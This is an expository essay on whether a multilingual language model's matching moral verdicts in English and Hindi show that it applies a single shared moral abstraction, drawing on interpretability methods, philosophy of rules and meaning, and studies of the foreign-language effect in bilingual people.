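# Whether matching moral judgments across languages show that a model applies the same moral abstractions

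## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and most of the well-known ones work in many languages. People ask them moral questions in those languages, and researchers have begun to compare the answers. In one example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. Joe is standing on a footbridge over the track, behind a workman with a heavy backpack. If Joe pushes the man off, the man will die, but his weight will stop the trolley and save the five. When asked in English whether Joe may push the man, a model answers that he may not. It gives the same answer when asked in Hindi.

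The model gave the same verdict in both languages. A verdict here is the moral answer to a case ("permissible", "wrong"), apart from any reasons that come with it. The matching verdicts don't show whether the same feature of the push counted against it both times. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* makes the same criticism of research on people, arguing that we learn very little from someone's judgment that an act is forbidden unless we also know which moral reason governed the choice.

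The gap matters most for cases nobody has tried yet. A thorough test in English is a fair guide to what the model will do in Hindi if one consideration drives the verdicts in both languages, but a poor guide if two different considerations happen to agree on the tested cases. A similar worry exists within a single language. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. It adopts Haas and colleagues' idea of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments.

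### How one network gives verdicts in two languages

A multilingual model uses the same weights to process English and Hindi. It cuts the text into words or pieces of words, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for a given word or piece at a given layer is called the hidden state. Each layer adds its output to that list, and later layers compute the answer from the result.

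Multilingual models seem to share representations across languages mainly in their middle layers. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) cites a study of several multilingual models in which the neurons that fire for a single language sat mostly in the first and last layers. This fits the account in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) of a shared multilingual space followed by language-specific decoding. Shared middle layers make a common moral consideration possible but don't show that there is one, because a network with such layers can still run separate computations for separate languages. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) raise the same issue for school arithmetic in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. A model may solve a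 problem in six languages with shared internal features, or with language-specific computations whose outputs merely look alike.

Researchers get a model's verdict in several ways. In a forced choice, the model picks from fixed options, such as yes and no. In a rating, it places the act on a scale; *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses seven points, from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". In free text, the model answers in its own words, and a person or a second model sorts the reply into a category. Many studies also ask for a rationale, the reasoning text that the model writes with its verdict. For example, in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), Farid, Lin and colleagues had models reason step by step in each of six languages before judging whether an act was permissible. They concluded that the judgments diverge across languages while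 the moral abstractions behind them largely do not.

The method used to elicit a moral judgment can change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on 1,200 versions of everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. They used three formats, asking for the verdict first, asking for the explanation first, or giving the story without instructions and classifying the free reply afterwards. The first two formats agreed only 67.6% of the time, and all three agreed in only 35.7% of cases.

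One problem with yes/no questions is that a model can favor one answer word whatever the question asks. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models about twenty dilemmas, varying whether the question used "approve" or "oppose" and which option came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, showed a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. Of that, −0.70 was a bias toward the word "no" and −0.21 a bias toward the option listed last. If a similar bias applies to the Hindi word for "no", the model will tend to answer "no" to the footbridge question in both languages, largely regardless of the dilemma itself.

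### Two rules that agree on sixteen dilemmas out of twenty

A moral abstraction is a general consideration or rule that applies to cases that differ in wording and detail. For example, "harm used as a means" covers both Joe's push and a surgeon killing a patient to give his organs to five others, though the two stories share few words.

Suppose a model condemns only harm used as a means when asked in English, and only harm done by personal force when asked in Hindi. Nobody has found a model like this, but both rules are real candidates from moral psychology. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) presents cases where one rule applies without the other, and it is the source of the footbridge story with Joe and the backpack. Harm is a means when the agent intends it as the way to his goal, and a side effect when he merely foresees it. Harm involves personal force when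 the agent's own muscles generate the force that strikes the victim, whether he uses his hands or a pole. Dropping someone through a trapdoor does not count, because gravity supplies the force.

Suppose a researcher gives the invented model twenty dilemmas of four types:

| Type of case | How many | Means? | Force? | Verdict in English | Verdict in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push: Joe pushes the workman into the trolley's path | 8 | yes | yes | wrong | wrong |
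| Switch: Joe diverts the trolley to a side track, where it kills one man | 8 | no | no | permissible | permissible |
| Trapdoor: Joe drops the workman onto the track by remote control | 2 | yes | no | wrong | permissible |
| Collision: Joe, running across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, knocks a man off it | 2 | no | yes | permissible | wrong |

Cross-language agreement is the share of cases on which a model gives the same verdict in two languages. Over the whole set, it is 16 out of 20, or 80%. But a test with only push and switch cases would show perfect agreement, however many of them it included. Only the trapdoor and collision cases are diagnostic, meaning that the two candidate rules give different verdicts on them.

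This can happen by chance, since five dilemmas picked at random from the twenty include no diagnostic case about 28% of the time. Worse, neither of the two most famous trolley cases, the footbridge push and the switch, distinguishes these rules.

When Greene and colleagues compared four such dilemmas across 366 people, physical force made an act less acceptable only when the harm was also intended as a means. This suggests a third rule, which condemns harm that is both intended as a means and caused by physical force. On the sixteen push and switch cases, this rule gives the same verdicts as the other two.

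The matching verdicts may also come from something that is not moral. Suppose whoever wrote the sixteen dilemmas used harsh words in the push cases ("shoves", "victim") and neutral ones in the switch cases, and the translator kept the tone. A model that answers "wrong" whenever the wording is negative would then give the same sixteen verdicts in both languages without attending to means or force. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in their English-language study that presentation does affect verdicts. Retelling a dilemma from a different point of view, with the conflict unchanged, flipped the verdict 24.3% of the time. Trivial edits flipped it 7.5% of the time, which is mostly within the range by which the models' verdicts varied anyway.

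### Three readings of "applies the same abstraction"

The invented model plainly does not apply the same moral abstraction in both languages. It is harder to explain why, because "applies the same moral abstraction" has at least three meanings, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

On the dispositional reading, a model applies the same abstraction in English and Hindi if, in both languages, it would give the verdicts the rule requires in every actual and possible case, whatever goes on inside it. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, defends a view of this kind about belief: to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as believers in it do, whatever the underlying mental architecture. The invented model fails this test because its English and Hindi verdicts would differ on the trapdoor case, even if nobody ever asks about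 a trapdoor. Schwitzgebel's view also allows for in-between cases, since a person can fit the profile of a believer to some degree. Similarly, a model could fit the profile of a rule closely in English and loosely in Hindi.

The representational reading looks inside. It requires one internal variable, some part of the hidden state, that encodes the consideration in both languages: it takes one value when the harm is a means and another when it is not, whether the story is in English or Hindi. "Encodes" can be given a minimal sense with the help of information theory. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information,

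I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. A hidden state carries information about "means" if this quantity is above zero for the two. Here the sixteen easy dilemmas cause trouble again. In every one of them means and force are both present or both absent, so a hidden state that carries information about one carries exactly as much about the other. No measurement on those sixteen could establish which of them the model encodes.

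Researchers can also easily mistake two similar variables for one. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes models that were each trained on a single language and share no parameters. Their internal representations of parallel sentences still have a similar geometry, so a rotation can map one model's representations onto another's. Similar English and Hindi states in a single model could likewise come from two separate variables that encode similar things.

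The causal reading requires the same variable to produce the verdict in both languages, not just to be encoded. Yetman illustrates the difference with a street map. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the printer's, but its owner uses only the street information to get around. He therefore reserves the word "representation" for states that the system exploits and that play a mechanistic role in its behaviour, which is close to the causal reading. It is useful to keep encoding separate, because some experiments establish only that a model encodes something.

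The invented model can pass on one of these readings and fail on another. If a single variable registers harm as a means in both languages, but the Hindi verdict still depends on force, the model passes on the representational reading and fails on the other two. If it instead has a separate variable for each language, and each tracks means perfectly and decides the verdict, the model would match the rule on every possible case. It would then pass on the dispositional reading without a variable common to both languages. Even a common cause does not guarantee common verdicts, since the same variable could feed a stricter cut-off in one language than in the other.

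"Applies" fits the causal reading best, because a model doesn't apply a rule that it encodes but never uses. The variable must also encode a moral consideration. Otherwise, the model whose verdicts depend on harsh wording would count as applying the same moral abstraction, because a single variable for tone produces its verdicts in both languages.

### Shared and language-independent

An abstraction is shared when a model uses it in the same way in two or more languages. It is language-independent when it does not depend on any one of them, which is a stronger claim. A model might learn about harm and blame almost entirely from English text, convert Hindi input into representations close to its English ones, and base its judgments on those. The abstraction would then be shared between English and Hindi but would still depend on English.

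This is plausible because English makes up so much of the training data. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) reports earlier findings that models trained mostly on English seem to route other languages through English internally, which researchers call pivoting, while models with a different training mix pivot differently. However, *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites work in which the shared intermediate representations were largely independent of the language mix in training. Neither line of work is specifically about moral considerations. Showing that English and Hindi share a moral abstraction would not settle whether the judgments Hindi speakers receive owe anything to Hindi.

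### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off the hidden state, such as whether the harm in the story is a means. If it succeeds, the hidden state contains that information. This is a low bar because, as *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) points out, if every prompt has its own distinct hidden state, anything one can extract from the prompt can in principle be extracted from the hidden state too. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property from the hidden state to test whether the model was using it, though removing one property cleanly is difficult when the model may store several intertwined.

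To steer a model, a researcher first finds a direction in its hidden state that correlates with a property, for instance by taking the average difference between the hidden states for stories with and without harm as a means. The researcher then adds that direction to the hidden state while the model runs and checks whether the verdict changes. A change shows that the direction can affect the answer, but the model may not rely on that direction when it isn't steered.

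Activation patching copies part of a model's hidden state from its run on one input into its run on another. If the same variable decides both verdicts, copying the part that encodes "means" from the English trapdoor case into the Hindi run on the switch case should change the Hindi answer from "permissible" to "wrong". In the invented model the answer would not change, because its Hindi verdict depends on force. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call this an interchange intervention in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and use it as the basis for a formal account of what it takes for a network to carry out a given computation.

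A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction is a feature, meant to respond to one recognisable condition. Bogdanov and Huang's autoencoders have between 8,192 and 12,288 features and allow 128 to be active at a time. If the same feature is active for the English and Hindi versions of a story, that is some evidence of a shared variable, though weaker than it looks. When Bogdanov and Huang swapped the values of shared features between languages in arithmetic problems, languages with more similar features were not consistently more interchangeable.

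## Philosophical arguments for and against inferring a shared rule from matching answers

Philosophers argued about whether identical answers reveal an identical rule long before language models existed. Their examples concern sums, chess games, rabbits and imaginary planets, but they apply fairly directly to a model that labels the push in the footbridge dilemma as wrong in both English and Hindi.

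The inference from matching verdicts to a shared rule has a strict version and an inductive version. The strict version holds that verdicts cannot match without a shared rule, so a single coherent case of matching verdicts without one refutes it, however far-fetched the case is. The inductive version holds that a match makes a shared rule more likely, so such cases undermine it only if they are realistic.

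### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines that he has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone now asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that he should have answered 5, because in the past he used "plus" for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Kripke's past sums fit quus just as well as they fit addition.

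A moral version is easy to construct. Take a rule that condemns harm used as a means in every dilemma researchers have already tried, and harm by personal force in all the rest. A model that followed the ordinary means rule in English and this odd rule in Hindi would have shown perfect agreement up to now. The argument runs:

1. A researcher has only finitely many verdicts from a model in each language.
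2. Any finite set of verdicts fits at least two rules that disagree about some case outside the set.
3. So matching verdicts are compatible with one rule in English and another in Hindi.

This defeats the strict inference from any finite test. It also shows that the inductive inference needs an assumption that the data don't supply. Suppose a model has given matching verdicts in English and Hindi on twenty dilemmas, and ten more remain untested. Each language has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of verdicts on those ten, so there are 1,024 × 1,024 possible pairs, and the two languages agree throughout in only 1,024 of them. Someone who considered every pair equally likely would put the chance of full agreement at 1 in 1,024, the same as if she had never seen the twenty matches. She can learn from the matches only if she already thinks some patterns are more likely than others, such as those that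 a simple rule would produce.

Many different rules can fit the same answers, but this problem is less serious than it sounds. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, and physicists still prefer the smooth ones and take new measurements where the candidates differ. Researchers can similarly test a model on moral cases where the candidate rules give different answers.

Kripke's own claim goes much further than this ordinary problem of limited data, because his sceptic allows himself unlimited data and still argues that no fact makes it true that Kripke meant plus. Kripke's dispositions to give certain answers don't settle what he meant. They are finite, since some numbers are so long that he would die before he had read them, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. If a man regularly forgets to carry, his answers fit some function other than addition, yet we say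 he adds badly, not that he correctly computes something else. Kripke also considered machines, whose gears can slip or melt. Whether a given output is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended.

Mistakes are a problem for the dispositional reading, which looks only at the verdicts a model would give. If a model condemns the trapdoor killing in English and permits it in Hindi, it may have two rules, or it may have one rule and misapply it in Hindi because it was trained on less Hindi text. The weights determine which answer the model gives, but not whether that answer is a mistake. A strict version of the reading implies that no fallible person or model ever applies a rule, while a looser version needs some principle for telling mistakes from exceptions.

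But Kripke's sceptic gives no special reason to doubt the step from English to Hindi. If he is right, there is no fact about which rule the model applies even in English, or about which rule anyone applies to anything. David Lewis replied in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some candidate meanings are more natural than others, and that this favours plus over quus. Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, responded that we may say a person means plus when his answers agree often enough with those of his community. On that view, agreement matters more than it did before the sceptic's challenge, because it is part of what entitles anyone to talk of rules.

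Part of the causal reading also survives the sceptic's argument. A researcher can determine whether one component of a network drives the verdicts in both languages without deciding what that component represents. The sceptic can only dispute what it represents, by asking why it encodes harm as a means rather than some quus-like variant.

### Identical behaviour from different processing

Testing more cases helps against the ordinary version of Kripke's problem. It would not help against the machine that Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, invented to attack behaviourist accounts of intelligence. People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team that lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing whatever his Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that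 begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the interrogator's next sentence it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far. Block then argues:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type.
2. It has, in his phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of every reply.
3. So a capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how the replies come about.

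One could imagine two such lists for moral verdicts. One team writes down every English dilemma of up to a hundred words, with the verdict that the means rule gives. Another team does the same in Hindi, and a machine looks up each dilemma in the list for its language. Its verdicts would match across the two languages for every dilemma within the length limit, so it would satisfy the dispositional reading for those dilemmas. But it would fail on both the representational and the causal reading, because nothing in the machine represents whether a harm is a means, and no part of the English list affects a Hindi verdict.

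This shows that the strict inference fails on those two readings. It matters less for the inductive one, because nobody could build the machine. A vocabulary of a thousand words gives 10³⁰⁰ strings of a hundred words. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for a network with perhaps a trillion weights to store.

A large model could easily store sixteen well-known dilemmas and their usual verdicts in both languages, so Block's machine is a realistic rival explanation whenever the test consists of famous cases. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly because of the grandmasters' skill. Similarly, if a model has memorised what English and Hindi writers say about the footbridge dilemma, its matching verdicts are evidence that the writers agreed with each other.

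*Psychologism and Behaviorism* also warns against the opposite mistake. Block describes Martians who behave just as humans do but whose minds work differently, as two machines might if one drew inferences directly from English sentences and the other first translated them into an artificial logical language. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. A model could similarly work on Hindi directly but convert English into some other format, and still be sensitive in both languages to whether harm is used as a means. Separate processing rules out a single shared variable but doesn't show that the model has two different moral rules.

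*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes the conclusion Block drew from his example. It agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this and that its internal processes are irrelevant. If this is correct, a sufficiently demanding conversation would expose a lookup table, and the dispositional reading would be safer than Block's example suggests. The causal reading would still be unsupported, because even good evidence that a system is intelligent in two languages leaves open whether it relies on one mechanism or two.

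### Agreement without a common theory

People often agree for different reasons. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how participants in a legal dispute agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation of it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. Sunstein's lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the point to democratic discussion and other parts of social life. They open with a passage in which John Stuart Mill observes that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

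In the footbridge case, a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, may condemn the push because people would live in fear if such killings were allowed. A Kantian may condemn it because Joe treats the workman as a tool. Both can agree that one may not kill a bystander without his consent, even if they disagree about why. The argument against the inference is that people with different theories regularly reach the same verdict, so a matching verdict does not reveal a common theory. A language model learns from text by people who hold all these theories, and those who write in Hindi may hold different theories from those who write in English.

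The argument is weaker against shared moral abstractions than against shared theories. Sunstein's lawyers share a low-level explanation as well as a result. "Harm used as a means" is closer to that level than to a complete moral theory, and a utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept it as a rule of thumb. So the English and Hindi verdicts might well come from one moral abstraction even if they share nothing deeper. Lawyers also have motives that a model lacks. They have a case to decide and reasons to show each other respect, which encourages them to stop at a level where they agree. A model's English and Hindi answers are not negotiated in this way, although the texts it learned from may record the results of many such negotiations.

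When two theories disagree, they usually disagree about unusual cases. Sunstein's point is therefore relevant to the dispositional reading, because agreement on ordinary cases is a poor guide to agreement on unusual ones. It is also relevant to the causal reading, because different considerations can produce the same verdict.

### Can a broad match be what sharing a concept consists in?

All the arguments so far assume that a rule is separate from the behaviour that serves as evidence for it. Interpretationists deny this. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter among speakers of a language she doesn't know. She can observe which sentences they hold true in which circumstances, and from this she has to work out both what they mean and what they believe. She can do so only by assuming that they are mostly consistent and mostly right by her own standards,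 which is known as the principle of charity. Davidson held that there is nothing more to a speaker's meanings and beliefs than what a fully informed interpreter could learn.

Applied to a model, the argument is:

1. To have a moral concept is to behave in ways that the best interpretation explains by attributing that concept.
2. If a model's behaviour matches widely enough in English and Hindi, the best interpretation attributes the same concept in both.
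3. So a wide enough match is part of what sharing the concept consists in.

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a way to make "best interpretation" more exact. Dennett holds that data contain a real pattern if a description shorter than a full list can reproduce them, perhaps with some errors. The invented model, which follows the means rule in English and the force rule in Hindi, gave forty verdicts on twenty dilemmas, and a plain list of them takes 40 bits. The single rule "wrong if and only if the harm is a means" predicts 36 of the forty. A description using this rule must state the rule and also identify the four exceptions, which takes about 16.5 bits because there are 91,390 ways to choose four verdicts from forty. The description "means in English, force in Hindi" has no exceptions but has to state a second rule. As more trapdoor and collision cases are added, the list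 of exceptions grows, and the two-rule description eventually becomes shorter.

Dennett's criterion thus gives the right result for the invented model, but only because the set contained diagnostic cases. On the sixteen push and switch cases alone, one rule reproduces every verdict, so a second is unnecessary. Interpretationists therefore need diagnostic cases as much as anyone else. Dennett also accepted that two interpretations with different exceptions might do equally well, and that there might then be no further fact about which was right.

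"Widely enough" also requires much more than verdicts. Someone who has the concept of using a person as a means can say why it matters, notice it unprompted, and connect the general principle with particular cases. Models have failed to make that connection even in one language. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review from a philosophy research group at the Australian National University, describes a 2024 comparison of two questionnaires by Nunes and colleagues. One asked how important various moral principles were, and the other asked for judgments of concrete scenarios. The first set of answers accounted for 17% to 38% of the variation in the second for people, but 1% to 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Newer models may do better, but the example shows how a model can give sensible answers on each questionnaire without the connections an interpreter would look for.

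Even a perfect match across languages would establish a shared concept only on the dispositional reading. An interpretationist can say that a broad match settles whether the model has the concept without knowing whether one internal variable or two produce the answers. Block's critics could accept his lookup table as a competent moral judge on these grounds, though I suspect few readers would agree.

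The principle of charity creates a further problem, because an interpreter who assumes that the Hindi answers are mostly sensible by English standards will tend to translate them to fit that assumption. Her translations will then create some of the agreement she finds.

### The argument from economy

Only one of the arguments in favour of the inference reaches inside the model. A network has a limited number of weights, and training adjusts them to predict text in dozens of languages. The argument from economy is that:

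1. One mechanism that serves many languages takes up fewer weights than a separate mechanism for each.
2. Weights that the network saves in this way can improve its predictions elsewhere.
3. Training therefore tends to produce common mechanisms.
4. So when moral verdicts match across languages, a common mechanism is the likely cause.

If this argument is right, it supports a shared abstraction on the representational and causal readings, which interpretationism does not address. The argument concerns what is likely, so it is compatible with the possibility of Block's machine, and it also explains why a language model can't be such a machine.

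The case for expecting a shared mechanism depends largely on how scarce the weights are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that detecting harm used as a means took a million weights. Separate copies for twenty languages would take 20 million, or 0.25% of a model with eight billion. A shared mechanism would save so little that training might never produce one. A larger model has more spare capacity, so it has less need to share. Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same data would therefore help test the argument, but larger models also tend to learn more general patterns for other reasons, which would confound the comparison.

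Matching answers could also come from duplication in the training data. If English and Hindi encyclopaedias, essays and forum posts give much the same verdicts on the trolley problem, a model can learn them separately in each language and give matching answers without a shared mechanism. In that case, agreement should be good on famous dilemmas and poorer on new ones. A shared mechanism should carry over even to a kind of dilemma that the Hindi training text never discusses. The scarcity of Hindi text helps to distinguish the two explanations, because a model trained on little moral discussion in Hindi must have got its Hindi verdicts largely from somewhere else.

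Similar internal representations would not settle whether a model applies a shared rule. Such similarities also arise between models that share no parameters, where pressure to share weights cannot explain them. Experiments that intervene on a model's internal states, such as those on grammar and arithmetic, are a better test of whether it reuses a mechanism.

A model could also use the same mechanism across languages without that mechanism being a moral one. If economy is the criterion, it favors a crude shortcut over a moral rule. MINT Lab cites a study by Jin and colleagues (2022) of when people and models judge it acceptable to break a rule. The models relied heavily on literal rules and on associations with single words, with a correlation of 0.902 for certain keywords. A detector for words like "kill" and "shove", attached to the vocabulary of every language, would be economical, shared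 and causally effective, but it would not be the kind of moral abstraction researchers are looking for. Routing Hindi through representations learned from English would also be economical, but the shared abstraction would then depend on English.

So the argument from economy gives some reason to expect, before anyone examines the model, that the languages share something within it, but much less reason to expect that what they share is a moral consideration.

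### What counts as the same moral concept

To say that a model gave the same verdict twice, a researcher must already have translated one of the answers. W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), argued that this step is less secure than it looks. A rabbit runs past, a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai", and a visiting linguist writes down "rabbit". But the speaker could have meant a stage in the life of a rabbit, or a set of rabbit parts that are still attached to each other. Pointing won't help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine's argument has three premises:

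1. The only evidence for a translation is what speakers are disposed to say and accept in observable circumstances.
2. Translation manuals that conflict with each other can fit all of that evidence, if each makes compensating changes elsewhere.
3. There is nothing beyond this evidence for a translation to be right or wrong about.

Quine concluded that there is often no fact about which translation manual is correct. Noam Chomsky replied that this is only the ordinary gap between evidence and theory, which linguistics shares with physics, and that Quine had no good reason to treat translation as a special case. Quine himself held that the indeterminacy already arises between speakers of the same language. His argument, like that of Kripke's sceptic, applies equally within English, so it cannot show that the step from English to Hindi is especially doubtful.

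The everyday version of Quine's problem is more troublesome for researchers. The Hindi word *galat* covers a wrong sum as well as a wrong act, while *anuchit* is closer to "improper". A model might be more likely to call the push *anuchit* than *galat*, so whether its Hindi and English verdicts match depends on which Hindi word the researcher counts as "wrong". That choice affects the data that all three readings start from.

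Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a different question about moral words in "New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth" (1991). Their target was the theory that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. On Earth, they suppose, the properties that regulate moral words are of the kind that consequentialists care about. Twin Earth is much the same as Earth, but its inhabitants feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily, and the properties that regulate their moral words are deontological, having to do with duties and not with outcomes. Both populations use "wrong" to decide what to do and to criticise each other. The argument continues:

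1. If an Earthling calls an act wrong and a Twin Earthling denies it, they disagree. They are not just using one sound in two senses.
2. Such a disagreement requires a common meaning.
3. So people can mean the same by "wrong" although different properties regulate their use of the word.

The invented model is a small version of the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment. Its English verdicts depend on whether harm is used as a means, while its Hindi verdicts depend on personal force. If Horgan and Timmons are right, its English "wrong" and its Hindi *galat* could still express one concept, provided that both have the same practical role. The model would then have the same concept of wrongness in both languages but different abstractions for deciding what counts as wrong. Predicting its Hindi verdict on the trapdoor case requires knowing the abstraction it uses in Hindi. On the causal reading,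 the example therefore separates two things that the phrase "same moral concept" conflates. On the dispositional reading, it shows that a shared word for "wrong" does not guarantee matching verdicts.

Janice Dowell, in "The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth" (2016), questioned the intuition on which the argument depends. She argued that competent English speakers have no special authority about what a word means in a language that nobody speaks. There is also some doubt about whether moral words play the same practical role for language models as they do for people. A person who sincerely calls an act wrong is usually less inclined to do it, but Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) write in *Beyond Verdicts* that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. If "wrong" is only loosely connected to what a model does in English, a similar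 connection in Hindi is weak evidence that the model applies the same moral concept in both languages.

### The facsimile problem

Julia Haas and colleagues restated several of these worries for language models in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the facsimile problem arises because models predict the next word from patterns in their training text. That text contains the standard moral test questions, their usual answers and much commentary, so a model can answer well by reproducing what people wrote. Block made the same point about echoes, but his example was hypothetical.

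Haas and her co-authors leave open the possibility that models could have moral competence. One of them, Joshua May, is quoted in UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and believes that current systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it. They propose testing models with questions the models have not seen before. One involves an artificial insemination that makes a father the half-brother of his own child. People have written little about such families, and the case superficially resembles incest, so a model that relies on familiar associations is likely to misjudge it.

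Haas and colleagues also propose varying details within a question, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but not when it protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The language of a question often seems as irrelevant as the day of the week. But a model that ignored every detail would also give the same answer in every language, so stability across languages is informative only if the same model's answers change, in each language, when a relevant detail changes. They add that norms differ between cultures. A change of language may also change the cultural context, and then a different verdict could be the competent one.

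However, whether a model is morally competent is a separate question from whether it applies the same abstraction across languages. A model could apply one foolish rule in every language, and so share an abstraction without being competent. It could also respond to the use of harm as a means in English and to the victim's lack of consent in Hindi. Both are respectable moral reasons, so the model might be competent in each language without applying a shared abstraction.

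Snoswell and colleagues examined how researchers had tested moral competence in practice. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, and all but one evaluated models on their verdicts. In 52 of the papers, the researchers compared the verdicts with some standard of correctness, such as the majority view of paid annotators. In 33 they asked for justifications, but in none did they investigate whether the justifications genuinely grounded the verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues' case against this practice can be set out as follows:

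1. On most complex moral questions reasonable people disagree, so there is no single correct verdict to match.
2. What we expect of one another is reasonableness: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons for them, consistency across morally similar situations, and mistakes that are themselves reasonable.
3. A justification is valuable only if it expresses a consideration that the agent would treat as equally binding in similar cases.
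4. So verdicts alone are a poor measure of moral competence.

Cross-language agreement compares a model with itself and needs no correct answer, so the point about disagreement does not affect it, but the point about justifications does. If a model explains in English that Joe may not use the workman as a means, and that consideration has no influence on its verdict when the same story is in Hindi, then by this standard, which is very close to the causal reading, the explanation was worth little in English either.

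Researchers, on the other hand, can observe consistency across similar situations only through verdicts or other behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues object to relying on verdicts alone, but their own standard still uses them. Asking for better reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) revisits the pessimistic findings of recent research, including a benchmark that grades models' moral reasoning in 1,000 cases against criteria written by people. A grader can use such criteria to judge whether the written reasoning is good, but can't tell from the text whether that reasoning produced the verdict.

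Snoswell and colleagues also object that nearly all the papers used short stories in which the writer had already picked out the morally relevant features. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. A Hindi translation of such a story keeps the same selection, so the English and Hindi verdicts may match partly because one writer decided what mattered. MINT Lab describes an English-language experiment by Kilov and colleagues (2025) that suggests how large the effect of this selection can be. Models generally outperformed people without training in ethics on standard stories, but several did significantly worse than people when irrelevant details surrounded the relevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, became much worse at identifying which features mattered.

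### How much of the inference survives

On the representational and causal readings, matching verdicts do not imply a shared abstraction, however many there are. The pair of lookup tables would match on every case without any variable for harm as a means. A network with a separate variable for each language could also match on every case, and is a more realistic counterexample. On the dispositional reading, a match on every possible case would be enough, because the Hindi verdicts would fit any rule that the English verdicts fit. Researchers will never have verdicts on every possible case, so in practice the inference is inductive on this reading as well.

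Induction requires much less. A match supports a shared abstraction if it is more likely to occur with one than without one:

P(match | shared abstraction) > P(match | no shared abstraction)

None of the philosophical arguments rules out inferring a shared rule from matching answers. Kripke's odd rules and Block's complete tables are possible, but they are so improbable as accounts of a real network that they barely raise the probability of matching answers without a shared rule. Memorised answers, loaded wording and the case writer's own selection of features are far more plausible, and they can make a match nearly as likely without a shared rule as with one. They probably do so for the footbridge push. They are weaker explanations of a match on an unfamiliar trapdoor case that a Hindi speaker wrote from scratch, with the relevant feature buried among irrelevant details.

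## What studies of bilingual people show about the same inference

Psychologists also have to infer how people reach moral judgments from the judgments themselves. They have studied this problem for longer than researchers who work on models, and some of their methods need only judgments on well-chosen cases. Bilingual people are the closest human comparison to a multilingual model because one mind handles both languages.

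### The foreign-language effect

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, tested whether people judge the footbridge dilemma differently in a language they learned late. Their first experiment randomly assigned 317 participants in the United States, Korea, France and Israel to read the dilemma in a native or a foreign language. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language. The gap varied a lot between groups. Among the Koreans, nobody who read the dilemma in Korean would push him, and only 7.5% of those who read it in English would. A group of 18 people in Israel had a gap of 65 percentage points, but the overall effect remained when the researchers excluded them.

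The 725 students in the second experiment were either native Spanish speakers who had learned English or native English speakers who had learned Spanish. Each student judged both the footbridge and switch dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, 18% would push the man when using their native language and 44% when using the foreign one. In the switch dilemma, 81% and 80% would divert the trolley.

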